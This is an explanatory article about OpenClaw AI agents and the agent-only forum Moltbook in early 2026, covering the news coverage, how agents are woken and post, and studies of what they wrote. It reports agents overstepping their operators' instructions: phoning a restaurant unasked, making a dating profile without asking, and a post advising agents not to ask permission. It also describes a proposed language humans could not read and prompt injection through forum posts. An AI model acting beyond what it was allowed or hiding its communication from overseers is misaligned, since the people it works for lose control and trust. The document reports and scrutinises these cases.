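# OpenClaw agents talking to one another in early 2026

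## What did the Wall Street Journal report in February 2026?

In the last week of January 2026, thousands of personal AI assistants began posting on Moltbook, a web forum that lets humans read but reserves posting for AI. Most of the assistants ran on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had released two months before. They wrote about debugging code and about the people they worked for. Some posts announced a religion, proposed a language that humans could not read, or promised to end the age of humans. The Wall Street Journal covered all this in an article in early February and on two podcasts within the week. Its coverage included the posts that made the forum famous and the lasting doubt about how many of them the assistants had come up with themselves, rather than on instructions from their users.

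### Language models, agents and OpenClaw

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its makers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing. According to Dobuski's ABC News report, *An AI-only social network now has more than 1.6M 'users'* (2026), this writing includes academic papers, news reports and YouTube comments, and often stories about machines that become self-aware. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the familiar products. A person types a question, the model returns an answer, and it does nothing more until the person types again. On its own, the model can only write text, so it cannot send an email or look at a calendar.

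An agent is a large language model connected to tools, memory and a schedule, so that it can act as well as answer. A surrounding program gives the model a text list of the available tools, such as a web browser or an email account. When the model writes a command for one of them, the program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. An agent can book a flight this way, through a series of searches, clicks and forms. Memory can be as simple as a folder of notes that the agent writes and later rereads. The schedule starts the agent at set times, without a message from a human. The person who sets up and runs an agent is its operator.

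OpenClaw supplies everything in that description except the model. It is open-source software, so anyone may read, copy and change the code, and it uses an existing model, which Scientific American's *OpenClaw* called its brain. It runs on the operator's own computer, and the operator talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of how the agents behaved on Moltbook, divides the program into three parts: a gateway that manages connections and runs the tools, a set of skills (text files that tell the agent how to do particular jobs), and a heartbeat (a timer that wakes the agent at intervals). When Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote the Scientific American piece, set up his agent, he had to give it a name, a personality and a "vibe". He settled on Cy, a "sharp and efficient" AI assistant. Other suggestions included "ghost in the machine" and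 "chaotic", so an agent that posts in an eerie voice may be using one its operator chose.

People used OpenClaw mostly for chores such as sending emails, summarizing inboxes, managing calendars and checking in for flights. When Béchard forwarded voice memos to Cy and asked for transcripts, the agent found transcription software online, installed it and saved the results to his desktop. Others were more ambitious. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, pointed to an operator whose agent had bought him a car by haggling with several dealers over email. Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, had not dared to install the software himself. An agent needs access to an inbox to answer email, and it also needs access to any files, passwords or payment cards that a task requires. Some operators bought a separate small computer to keep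 the agent away from their main one, but Willison observed that they still connected the agent to their private email.

### From a weekend project to a newspaper story

The fullest account of how Steinberger came to write OpenClaw is *AI Bots Have Social Media Now. It Got Weird Fast* (2026), an episode of The Journal, the daily podcast that the Wall Street Journal makes with Spotify. Angel Au-Yeung, the newspaper's reporter on the story, reached him in Vienna at two in the morning; he said too much was going on in the United States for him to sleep. He had sold his software company in 2021 for more than $100 million, burnt out, and by his own account barely touched a computer for a couple of years. In the spring of 2025 he tried the new AI coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found he could build alone in hours what would once have taken a team of ten about six months. One of the things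 he built was a personal assistant that he could text. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes the first version as a weekend project, a relay for WhatsApp messages that he made with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Early coverage uses several names for the same software. Willison (2026) later recovered the sequence from the project's version history: Warelay, Clawdis, Clawdbot, Moltbot, OpenClaw. "Clawd" was a pun on "Claude" and a lobster's claw, and Anthropic asked for a change on trademark grounds. In his announcement of the final name, published by OpenClaw, Steinberger explained that "Moltbot" came out of a brainstorm with the program's followers at five in the morning and referred to how lobsters molt to grow. He never liked the sound of it and dropped it within three days.

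Moltbook appeared during those three days and kept its name when the software was renamed. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, runs Octane AI, which sells AI shopping assistants to online stores. In *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that Schlicht wanted to give his own agent "a purpose that was more than just managing to-dos", and had it write the site's code on his instructions. Lichtenberg also raised the possibility that the forum was good advertising for Schlicht's business.

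| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger starts the project under the name Warelay |
| 3 December 2025 | He renames it Clawdis |
| 4 January 2026 | Clawdis becomes Clawdbot |
| 27 January 2026 | After Anthropic's request, Clawdbot becomes Moltbot |
| 28 January 2026 | Schlicht launches Moltbook |
| 30 January 2026 | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw |
| About 4 February 2026 | The Wall Street Journal publishes its article |
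| 6 February 2026 | The newspaper's technology podcast interviews Au-Yeung |
| 9 February 2026 | The Journal devotes an episode to the story |

OpenClaw was already a hit among programmers by its last name change. Steinberger counted more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where developers share code and mark projects they like, and two million visitors in a single week. But most of the wider public discovered OpenClaw through Moltbook, so they heard what the agents wrote to each other before they heard what the agents were for.

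### The article

The Wall Street Journal reported that the bots had "started talking to one another". It put the numbers at 1.6 million agents and half a million comments. It described a lobster-themed religion on the forum, the Church of Molt, and a proposal that agents develop a private language. It also warned that humans might have driven many of the posts. It reported Steinberger's view that the episode did not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches people across all kinds of mental work.

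Even if each of the half a million comments came from a different agent, about 1.1 million of the 1.6 million agents never commented. The larger figure was Moltbook's own count of registrations, and it had grown oddly fast. Willison's screenshot of the front page on 30 January shows 32,912 agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* reports that the site was claiming 1.5 million within 72 hours of its launch. It is hard to believe that the number of people running such fiddly software rose more than fortyfold in about a day. David Holtz of Columbia Business School, who had been collecting data from the forum, told Dobuski that the agents that had actually posted numbered in the tens of thousands, which is still a lot for a week-old website but far below 1.6 million.

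The Journal highlighted the religion and the language, and other outlets chose similar material. WYSU's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026), an NPR story of 4 February, opens with the question of whether computer programs can have faith or conspire against their makers. ABC's report of the same day quoted an "AI Manifesto" by an agent account named "evil". Such posts did exist, and anyone could read them, but these reports don't establish how typical they were. A reporter looking for the strangest of thousands of posts will find something very strange whatever the rest are like. Willison, browsing the forum in its first days, found plenty of what he called science fiction slop, but also practical notes, including one from an agent on how to control an Android phone remotely.

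The private language is a little less significant than it sounds, because the post that the podcast later read out proposed the idea rather than showing a working code. The post, written in plain English on a public forum, raised the question of whether agents should have a form of communication that humans cannot follow. It listed points for and against, including "true privacy between agents" as a benefit and the risk that humans might find it suspicious.

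### What the podcasts added

Au-Yeung explained the story on 6 February in WSJ's *The AI Assistants Are Talking To Each Other*, and at greater length on The Journal three days later. The longer episode described more ordinary threads on the forum, in which agents discussed the best way to debug a piece of code, shared heartwarming stories about their humans, and posted dating profiles, including one for a "snarky executive assistant with opinions" named Yvette. Agents also debated a bill of rights for themselves. The producers had a speech tool read several of the posts aloud, which makes generated text sound much more like a person.

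In the episode's most useful story, which doesn't involve Moltbook, an operator asked his OpenClaw agent to book a table at a particular restaurant. The agent tried the online reservation services OpenTable and Resy without success, then telephoned the restaurant using an artificial voice. The operator said he had never told it to call anyone. Steinberger called such agents resourceful, while Au-Yeung preferred "relentless".

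There is good evidence that OpenClaw agents could make phone calls. The podcast played a recording, from a different operator, of an agent asking a restaurant about walk-in tables for a party of four, and Béchard's agent Cy called him, on his instructions, as he was finishing his article. But one operator's word is the only evidence that the agent in this story decided to use the phone by itself. This is plausible, since a model that has failed with one tool will usually try the others it has.

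The story also shows why it was hard to say who was responsible for the Moltbook posts. The operator asked for the table, and the agent, if he is right, chose to make the phone call, though in one sense the operator made it. An operator who told an agent to join Moltbook and post something interesting was in much the same position, having asked for a post without choosing its subject. Other operators could dictate a manifesto word for word, which was very different, but readers of the forum saw a post under an agent's name in both cases.

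When the host asked how anyone could be sure that the agents were behind the posts, Au-Yeung answered that "it's hard to tell". Humans had certainly written some of the posts or ordered agents to write them, because people were admitting it online. But any given post, such as a dating profile, could have been directed by a human or written by an agent on its own. The Journal expressed the same doubt in its published description of the episode, questioning how much of the alarming material was "just humans messing around". A reporter could not have got much further in a week, because the posts carried no record of the instructions behind them, which were on the operators' own machines.

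Au-Yeung and her host had a fallback argument that, even if humans were feeding in the topics, the agents were still the ones responding, so they developed the conversation themselves. This is reasonable, but it depends on two facts that the podcast did not have. The agents would have to be replying without orders, and an operator can order a reply as easily as a post. There would also have to be a fair number of replies, and there was already evidence against that. Holtz had estimated, in a figure that Lichtenberg reported on 2 February, that 93.5 percent of the agents' remarks went unanswered, which suggests that most of the agents were hardly talking to one another.

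The episode included a range of opinions about the forum's significance. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had greeted it as momentous, while other experts thought it was overhyped. Steinberger compared it to performance art. Au-Yeung took comfort that her sources did not think machines were about to take over, but said she was very concerned about ten years from now.

The newspaper's coverage left three questions open: who wrote the posts, whether the agents were conversing, and what the episode meant. The third is hard to answer before the first two. If people wrote the scripture of the Church of Molt, we can learn from it about people, including what they find funny or frightening in a machine. If agents wrote it unprompted but ignored one another, we can learn something about the models and their training text, but very little about societies of machines. The forum showed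 what its most excited visitors believed they were seeing only if the agents wrote the posts themselves and changed what they wrote in response to other agents' posts.

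## Where did the agents meet, and how does an agent come to post?

Moltbook copies the layout of Reddit. An agent account can post, comment, reply in threads, and vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to a score called karma. Each post belongs to a topic community called a submolt, like a subreddit, and any agent can create one. Humans can read everything, but the site's pages give them no way to write. The front page that Willison captured on 30 January had one button for humans and another for agents, under the line "Humans welcome to observe."

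That page gave totals of 2,364 submolts and 3,130 posts, little more than one post per community. An agent can create a submolt with a single command, but needs other agents to help fill it. Some submolts found an audience. Agents traded technical tips in m/todayilearned, and m/blesstheirhearts was the favorite of Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an early collection of posts. Others had names such as "musicrecs" and "humanwatching". But in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected all the posts they could up to 16 February, removed the spam, and found that 66 percent of the rest were in a single submolt called "general".

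The agents don't seem to have had strong preferences among submolts either. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which submolt an agent would enter next, using ten weeks of records. Predicting the most popular submolts worked better than a standard method that learns each user's preferences from past behavior. Adding the agents' self-descriptions did not help, but these are short, and an agent's fuller character file might have improved the predictions.

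### Joining

To join, an operator sent the agent one line of text asking it to read Moltbook's skill file and follow the instructions. The file contained commands for the agent to run on the operator's computer. The first few downloaded the skill file and some companion files, including one about private messages. The rest let the agent register an account, read the forum, post, comment and create submolts.

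All of these commands use the site's programming interface, or API, which lets programs exchange data with the site without loading its pages. The agent identifies itself with an API key, which works like a long password.

After registering, the agent sent its operator a "claim" link, and the operator posted a message on X to confirm ownership. The claim connects an agent account to somebody's X account, which is useful if the agent misbehaves, but it doesn't prove that a working agent is behind the agent account. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, and that Gal Nagli, a security researcher, had his own agent register a million of them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of how much humans influenced the posts, notes that the site didn't limit the rate of registration. Nagli's registrations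 probably account for most of the strange jump in the site's numbers during its first days.

Many accounts were never claimed. By June 2026, the front page listed about 2.9 million registered agents, and humans had verified 206,839 of them (roughly 7 percent).

The skill file also included instructions to add a few lines to HEARTBEAT.md, the agent's list of regular tasks. Under these, if at least four hours had passed since its last visit to Moltbook, the agent was to download another file of instructions from the site, follow it, and record the time. One message from the operator thus led the agent to visit Moltbook regularly, and the operator didn't have to know the details. Willison warned that whoever controlled the website could change what all these agents did by editing one file.

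### From waking to posting

Suppose an operator has done this and left the computer on overnight. Within half an hour, the heartbeat timer sends the model a message in the place where the operator's messages usually go. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a help page dated 9 January, gives the default wording, under which the agent should read HEARTBEAT.md, consider outstanding tasks, and "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day.

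The model remembers nothing by itself, so OpenClaw, according to its documentation, inserts a set of text files into the prompt (the text that the model reads before writing) at the start of each session. AGENTS.md contains working rules, SOUL.md describes the agent's character, IDENTITY.md gives its name, and USER.md describes the operator. MEMORY.md holds whatever the agent has chosen to keep for the long term. The agent also has daily logs, and *Agent workspace*, OpenClaw's guide to these files, recommends that it read those for today and yesterday.

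The prompt usually also includes the agent's conversation history with its operator, because the heartbeat runs by default in the main session, where the two chat. In April 2026, OpenClaw's documentation put the history sent with each heartbeat at around 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), unless the operator chose a setting that left it out. So an agent about to post in public may have a long private conversation in its prompt. This matters a lot for what it writes, and it is not surprising that so many agents wrote about the people they worked for.

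Our agent now reads HEARTBEAT.md and finds the Moltbook lines. It compares the recorded time of its last visit with the current time. If less than four hours have passed, it moves on to other chores. Otherwise it downloads Moltbook's instructions and then the feed, a list of recent posts by other accounts. All of this text goes into the same prompt, and the model has no reliable way to treat the operator's words as orders and a stranger's post as only something to read. Someone can exploit this weakness by writing a post in the hope that agents will take it for an instruction, which is a form of prompt injection.

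The model then writes its next piece of text, which may be a command to vote, comment or publish a post. The agent makes its decision by writing this text, without a separate earlier step in which it forms a wish to speak. If nothing seems worth doing, it replies with HEARTBEAT_OK, a fixed code that OpenClaw removes so that it doesn't bother the operator.

An operator's earlier remarks can influence an agent's decision to post without determining what the post is about. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophy paper based on an archive of the forum's first twelve days, quotes a newcomer that introduced itself with a list of things it had learned in four hours of existence. The agent reported that its human had told it, in coarser language, to go and post while he scrolled on his phone. If that is true, the agent wrote the post at its human's prompting.

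To post, the agent runs a command that sends the text and the API key to Moltbook. This can happen while the operator is asleep, and the operator may get no notification. By April, OpenClaw ran the heartbeat by default without sending any message to the operator's chat, so an operator who wanted to know what the agent had published would have to check.

Finally, the agent records the time of its visit and may also note what it read or did in a daily log or MEMORY.md. Once the session ends, these notes are the main way one visit can affect the next. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University whose own agents posted on Moltbook, writes on its page *OpenClaw AI Agents*, "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." Agents can also rewrite SOUL.md, so an agent's character may drift over weeks without its operator editing the file.

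Operators sometimes help update their agents' memory files. Dominus, one of the earliest agent accounts on the forum, wrote that when it kept making the same mistake, its human would ask how to make sure it remembered. "Then we update my memory files together," it wrote. Lewis found that the account posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so software was clearly posting for Dominus at least some of the time.

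By the time an agent posts, then, its prompt contains the work of several authors:

| Text in the prompt | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| The message that wakes the agent | OpenClaw's developers, unless the operator replaced it |
| SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md | OpenClaw's developers at first, with changes by the operator or the agent |
| Recent chat | The operator and the agent |
| MEMORY.md and the daily logs | Mostly the agent |
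| The skill file and the Moltbook lines in HEARTBEAT.md | Moltbook |
| The feed | Other agents, and humans posting through agent accounts |

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of malicious posts on the forum, describes SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md as human-written files that determine what an agent believes and which topics it takes up, and calls the result "delegated agency". This is a fair account of responsibility, since the operator can edit or delete any of those files, but it overstates how much of them the operator wrote. An operator who accepted the defaults, picked a name and sent the one line about Moltbook had written almost none of the text the agent was working from.

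### Thirty minutes or four hours?

Accounts of how often the agents visited Moltbook differ by a factor of eight. In press coverage on 30 January, Schlicht said that they checked the site every thirty minutes or so. In the skill file that Willison quoted on the same day, the interval is four hours or more, and Li repeats that figure. Because Schlicht's and Willison's figures date from the same day, a change to the skill file probably doesn't explain the difference.

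There were probably two intervals, and people have been quoting one or the other. OpenClaw's heartbeat woke an agent every thirty minutes by default, according to the help page of 9 January. The Moltbook lines then allowed a visit only if four hours had passed since the last one. An agent on default settings would therefore wake about eight times for each visit, and would visit the forum every four to four and a half hours. Li conflates the two intervals, describing the heartbeat itself as waking agents every four hours or more.

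Neither interval was fixed. An operator could change the heartbeat or turn it off, and by April the default was an hour rather than thirty minutes for people who logged in to Anthropic's models in certain ways. The four-hour rule was even looser, because it was a written instruction to the model and no timer in the program enforced it. A model that misread the recorded time, or forgot to write it down, would visit early or late. An agent could also visit on schedule without posting, so its posts might be much further apart than its visits.

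OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs. Its upgrade guide, *Heartbeat migration*, explains the change. The standard job for a new installation still runs every thirty minutes.

### How the default files shaped the posts

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default text for that file, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It encourages the agent to have opinions and to find things amusing or boring. It also contains the words "Each session, you wake up fresh", and ends by inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The default IDENTITY.md, which mostly records a name, a "vibe" and an emoji, calls itself "the start of figuring out who you are". These wordings come from copies read between April and November 2026, and the versions on operators' computers in January may have been somewhat different.

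Such text could plausibly lead to posts about identity, because a language model continues from the text in its prompt. If the prompt contains a page about becoming someone, a forum full of other agents, and a request for a post, one of the more natural continuations is a post about what it is like to be an agent. A person who wanted a debugging assistant and never opened SOUL.md could get this result without intending it.

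Moltbook's own suggestions were more practical. Lewis quotes two from a version of the skill file that she first read in April: "share something you helped your human with today" and "ask for advice on a tricky problem". She observes that the site didn't specifically encourage reflection. If she is right, the encouragement for agents to write about themselves came mainly from OpenClaw's files and other agents' posts, while both OpenClaw and Moltbook encouraged stories about humans.

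Agents picked up the phrase "my human" from their instructions. The default heartbeat message already contained "your human" on 9 January, nearly three weeks before Moltbook opened, and the skill file used the same words. A model that reads "your human" several times a day will write "my human" when it refers to the same person. The agent that could control an Android phone, for example, posted that "my human gave me hands". Readers found the phrase funny or a little chilling because it made software refer to people as a dog might.

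Some of these stories were true, though the agents telling them may not have experienced the events themselves. Astral Codex Ten doubted one from m/blesstheirhearts, in which an agent recalled something from the previous year, because OpenClaw had hardly existed then. Other agents in the comments doubted it too. A commenter then found a Reddit comment that the agent's operator had written about eight months earlier, which confirmed the story. The agent can't have been running on OpenClaw when the events took place, so it had probably found them in a file or heard about them from its operator, and retold them as its own experience.

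Lewis argues that agents were drawing on their files when they described themselves. Steinberger began OpenClaw in late November 2025, and the main models that the agents ran on had finished training before Moltbook opened. What agents wrote about the forum, and most of what they wrote about OpenClaw, therefore had to come from text they received while running. Her first example is the seventh post on the site, which Dominus published on the evening of 28 January. In it, Dominus asks whether an agent that researches things and updates its own memory is experiencing anything or just executing instructions. The considerations it lists include that it has a MEMORY.md file and that its memory resets with each session.

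The argument works well for facts about files and sessions, but not for the worry about experience, which is common in the fiction and philosophy that models train on and which an operator could also have suggested. Lewis notes that the timing of this post doesn't prove that a machine sent it. To find out how much the default files matter, somebody would have to run the same model once with the default SOUL.md and once with a blank one, then compare the posts.

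The forum could keep a topic going, however it started. Li found that posts that followed the skill file's suggestions attracted 4.9 times as much engagement as other posts. That may be partly because many of them were posted early, when there was less competition for attention. Lewis describes a smaller loop, in which an agent writes "I", other agents reply to it as "you", and both words are in the first agent's prompt when it writes again.

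### A test that humans should fail

In its first days, Moltbook could not tell an agent from a person, because it received only a piece of text and a valid key. Some people copied the command from the skill file, typed in different text, and sent posts that looked to Moltbook exactly like an agent's. Moltbook also could not check the agent's files, which, as Li and colleagues point out, were on private computers it had no access to.

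In February Moltbook began requiring any account that submitted a post to solve a lobster-themed arithmetic problem, written in deliberately garbled text, within a short time. A language model can read the text almost at once, but a person needs longer. This reverses the usual CAPTCHA, such as a row of distorted letters, which keeps out bots by setting a task that people find easier than programs do.

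People can also use a language model to pass the test. Someone who has written a manifesto by hand can give the puzzle to a chatbot, paste in the answer and publish. A short script would automate this. *When Agents Talk* adds that a person can even pass the test manually, so the test isn't very strict about speed.

A correct answer is good evidence that someone or something solved the puzzle in time, most likely with a model involved, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the accompanying post. An agent that solved the puzzle itself might still have been publishing its operator's words, as instructed. Making the puzzle harder wouldn't change this, because a website can only check what a visitor is able to do at the moment of posting, and Moltbook's readers cared about where the text had come from.

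The puzzle could still stop the simplest spam programs, which contain no language model, and make posting by hand a little more work.

### Other meeting places

Social networks for bots existed before Moltbook. In July 2024 Lewis made a character on the app Butterflies, where AI characters posted pictures and commented on one another's feeds. She designed hers to apply existentialism to itself. It posted selfies in a beret, and within hours it had turned into a stock villain that wanted to destroy cities. It ignored the other bots' replies, and it ignored Lewis when she pointed out that it couldn't write the simplest computer program. An OpenClaw agent had tools, files it could reread, and work to do elsewhere, so it had more to write about than the Butterflies character and some chance of correcting itself.

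Other sites for agents appeared within days of Moltbook's launch. One was clawxiv, an imitation of arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review. On 31 January an account called JiroWatanabe published several papers there on memory, identity and ethics. One of them, "On the Nature of Agentic Minds", was the site's most upvoted paper. It cites Heraclitus, the philosopher Derek Parfit and Jorge Luis Borges, and argues that an agent's sessions are like raindrops, each complete in itself, rather than a continuous river. Other papers responded to it, including one presented as an experimental test of the rain and river model.

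This looks like a scholarly exchange and may have been one. Lewis considered it as a case study but decided against it because there were too few papers to judge who was behind them. Those who answered JiroWatanabe could have been independent agents, helper agents that JiroWatanabe had started itself, or people pretending to be agents.

MoltMatch was a dating site where agents looked for partners on behalf of their operators. One student discovered that his agent had made him a profile there without being asked. The case resembles that of the agent that telephoned a restaurant, except that this agent was presenting a real person to strangers. The default SOUL.md encourages both initiative and caution. A copy from November 2026 includes "Be resourceful before asking" and, a few lines later, "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." A model has to decide which instruction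 applies, and most people would want it to ask before making a dating profile.

Agents also met in places that were not built for them. Bau Lab's agents shared a Discord server, a kind of group chat, with the lab's researchers. One of the agents, Ash, managed a second server for experiments on how agents interact. Another, Flux, was created through a conversation with Ash instead of the usual setup by a human. The lab's page describes each agent and, for most of them, names the person the agent works for, so an outsider has a much better idea of who is talking there than on Moltbook.

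Agents could be unwelcome on sites that humans already ran. In March 2026 an agent named Tom complained on its blog that Wikipedia's editors had blocked it after asking whether there was a human behind its account. Tom admitted to being a bot but objected to the policy. Moltbook had the reverse problem, with humans posting on a site meant for agents.

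## What did the agents write about most of the time?

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was an early attempt to sort everything on Moltbook rather than pick out its strangest posts. The researchers, at the German computer security institute CISPA, downloaded 44,411 posts and 12,209 submolts dated before 1 February. Two people read a random 381 of the posts and drew up nine subjects and a five-step scale of harm. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then labeled almost the whole collection. On the 381 posts, its labels matched the human readers' about 92 percent of the time.

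Socializing was the largest subject, at 32 percent of posts. Many agents began with a greeting or a check-in. Abstract opinion came next at 20 percent, including a post about whether a bug on Mars is fixed during the twenty minutes the patch takes to reach Earth. Technology made up 12 percent, identity and consciousness 11, project promotion 10, and tokens and other economic matters 9. The model classified 3 percent as spam and just over 1 percent as politics.

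The most upvoted posts gave a very different impression. Self-declared kings and new cryptocurrencies filled most of the top ten, and the first had 316,857 upvotes when only 12,684 agent accounts had posted or created a submolt. Anyone who sorted the forum by votes saw posts from whoever had found a way to inflate the counts. Posts about the famous religion were also rare. *The Lobster Tank*, an analysis of 199,879 posts from 28 January to 20 February, counts 671, or roughly one in 300.

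### Five days of growth

On 28 January, 62 percent of the forum's 39 new posts were socializing. By 31 January, that share had fallen to 32 percent of 37,420 posts, as opinion, token promotion and project announcements became more common. Posts from 31 January make up 84 percent of the CISPA sample, so its overall percentages mostly describe that day. Agents created 6,985 submolts in one hour on the evening of 30 January, which suggests a script rather than a wave of new interests.

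Jiang and colleagues use a scale of harm with five levels: safe, edgy, toxic (insults and hate), manipulative (pressure to join or obey) and malicious (scams and attempts to steal passwords). They count the last three as harmful, and 19 percent of posts fell into those levels. Among technology posts, 93 percent were safe, compared with only 40 percent of political posts.

The harmful share tended to rise with the number of posts per hour, and it reached 67 percent in the hour from 16:00 UTC on 31 January. Jiang and colleagues compare this to people losing their individual judgment in a crowd, but spam from one agent may be a simpler explanation. An agent called Hackerclaw published 4,535 near-identical posts, seconds apart, around slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans." The peak hour contains 3,987 of the 4,634 posts that the model labeled toxic in the whole collection, and Hackerclaw's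 posts could account for most of them. This is an inference from the totals, which someone could check against the public dataset. Without that hour, the overall harmful share drops from 19 percent to about 9.

Some link between busy hours and harm would probably remain. But the busy hours also came later, after promoters and vandals had found the site, so crowding may not be the cause.

Hackerclaw's posts also show a weakness in the subject labels. The model labeled only 1,496 posts as spam, so it must have given at least 3,000 of Hackerclaw's posts other labels, most likely socializing or opinion.

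### Why the counts disagree

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with 122,438 posts up to 4 February and kept the 106,136 that were in English and had titles of more than one word. They used software to group titles with similar meanings into 150 clusters, which two of the researchers sorted into six themes. Identity and consciousness was the largest theme, at 31 percent, nearly three times the CISPA figure.

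Chen and colleagues, who studied the agents as informal learners, used keywords to sort 231,080 posts from 27 January to 16 February. Words such as "built" or "how" marked a post as practical, and words such as "conscious" or "feel" marked it as reflective. *The Lobster Tank* also sorts posts by keyword but can count one post under several subjects. For *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts from 27 January to 29 March, by far the largest set. He excluded automated commands for creating cryptocurrency and grouped the remaining 815,779 posts into 300 clusters.

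The table gives each subject's share in percent. A dash means there is no comparable figure. The ranges for Chen and colleagues cover three successive periods.

| Subject | Jiang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *The Lobster Tank* | Ayan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical work, tools and code | 12 | 22 | 15–18 | 29 | 29 |
| The forum itself | – | – | 9–14 | 29 | 9 |
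| Identity and consciousness | 11 | 31 | 10 | – | 7 |
| Greetings and socializing | 32 | 16 | 4–8 | – | 3 |
| Cryptocurrency | 9 | 18 | – | – | 11 |
| Left unsorted | 1 | 0 | 42–46 | – | 36 |

Much of the disagreement over how often agents wrote about identity comes from differing definitions. Jiang and colleagues had a separate category for opinion and philosophy, and adding it to identity gives 31 percent, the same as Li and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, but Li and colleagues sorted titles into six themes, and identity was the only one that suited philosophical titles. They also had no category for leftovers, so even a countdown to the rugby league season had to be placed in one of the six. The three narrower definitions, applied by different methods to different weeks, give 7 to 11 percent, so about a tenth is a reasonable estimate for posts about what it is to be an agent.

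Researchers categorized posts about memory in different ways. An agent may describe a practical problem, such as losing track of a long task, as a question of who it is. Li and colleagues put one such post under code. In it, an agent announced a new system for handling its tasks and added, "Memory isn't documentation. It's who you are." The CISPA definition puts memory under identity, Ayan groups it with consciousness, and *The Lobster Tank* treats it as a separate topic, the third most common.

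A post titled "Hello Moltbook" contains Chen and colleagues' keywords for both a greeting and talk about the forum, so *The Lobster Tank*'s 29 percent for the forum may include many such greetings. *The Lobster Tank* also gives an overall share of 29 percent for building things, but a range of 17 to 23 percent for the same subject over time. An overall share can't be higher than every share that went into it, so the two figures must be based on different word lists or totals.

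Changes over time are easier to compare because each count uses one method throughout. *The Lobster Tank* found that talk about the forum fell from 39 percent of posts on 31 January to 19 percent later, and that mentions of "my human" fell from 31 percent in the first three days to under 12 percent by the second week. Chen and colleagues found fewer greetings and less forum talk by mid-February, a modest rise in practical posts, and almost no change in reflection.

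In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one analyst sort 300 posts into groups with help from language models. A post could belong to several groups. Of the 300, 103 were about the agent's own work, 93 about science and technology (mainly AI and crypto), and 105 about philosophy, psychology, governance or policy. About 120 promoted something or sought company. The researchers had deliberately included 60 unusual posts and 60 that were hard to label, so these aren't exact proportions for the forum, but they support the impression that agents wrote about work at least as much as about their inner lives.

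The evidence on tone is less reliable. Li and colleagues used one program to rate 65 percent of posts neutral, 25 percent positive and 10 percent negative. With a second program, they found happiness in 16 percent and fear in only 2 percent. Dube and colleagues used a very similar emotion program and found fear in 40 percent of the posts that showed any emotion. Their human readers agreed with the program on only half of a sample of posts. Dube and colleagues suspect that the program mistakes cautious, hedged writing for fear, which is plausible because language models hedge a lot.

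### Posts that were not meant for reading

Ayan found that 62.8 percent of the 2.19 million posts in the forum's first two months were token operations, lines of code that nearly all requested units of a cryptocurrency. A typical one asked for 100 units of a token called CLAW. An outside website read these posts and credited the tokens to the agent account that posted them, so Moltbook served as a free public ledger. On 9 February, the busiest day, 96 percent of 371,221 posts were of this kind.

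The accounts that posted commands were mostly different from those that wrote about debugging or consciousness. Only 3.7 percent of posting accounts did both. By March, agents were posting about as many commands as ordinary posts each day.

Ayan argues that earlier studies produced odd results because they mixed the commands with conversation. This can't explain much of the CISPA study, whose sample ended before the rush and contained only about 12 percent economic posts and spam combined. But the mixing matters a lot for data from February. For *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected 68,228 posts up to 9 February and discarded 58 percent as token spam. Most of the same team downloaded the forum again on 16 February for their larger study of informal learners and found only 2 percent spam. By then, Moltbook had deleted 57,093 of the posts they had seen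 a week earlier, most of which contained words such as "mint" and "CLAW".

Agents also repeated ordinary text. *The Lobster Tank* classes 84 percent of its posts as unique, rising to 98 percent after 5 February. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis, reports that nearly a third of the posts that fitted any topic were machine-made boilerplate, and that one title, "Help my dream come true - uwu queen", appeared 413 times.

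Some repetition was not part of a campaign. In *Moltbook Anatomy*, the blogger altsoph describes an agent named RosaBot that wrote that it died whenever its session ended and woke to read MEMORY.md. It published almost the same post every few hours. One was called "Every 30 Minutes, I Die", and 30 minutes is the default heartbeat interval. RosaBot may have repeated itself because it kept no record of what it had posted and read the same files and forum each time it woke.

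### Some ordinary posts and their replies

Jiang and colleagues' example of socializing is a post titled "Hey Moltbook!" in which an agent reports another check-in from the main session and says it is happy to be here. Other agents could learn little from the post except that the account existed and its software was running, so they had little to answer. Even after Ayan excluded the token commands, 39 percent of posts had no comments.

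In "The Nightly Build", from 29 January, an agent describes a 3 a.m. routine of fixing one small annoyance for its sleeping operator, such as writing a shortcut for checking a log. One commenter planned to set up the same routine that night, while another objected that "the trust model underneath needs nuance". An agent reading the post could copy the routine with a single scheduled job. It could also pick up a riskier habit, since the post advises agents not to ask permission to be helpful. Ayan quotes a different post about nightly builds, which sensibly requires everything done overnight to be reversible, with no deletions. Programmers have long used the term "nightly build", so the second agent may not have read the first agent's post.

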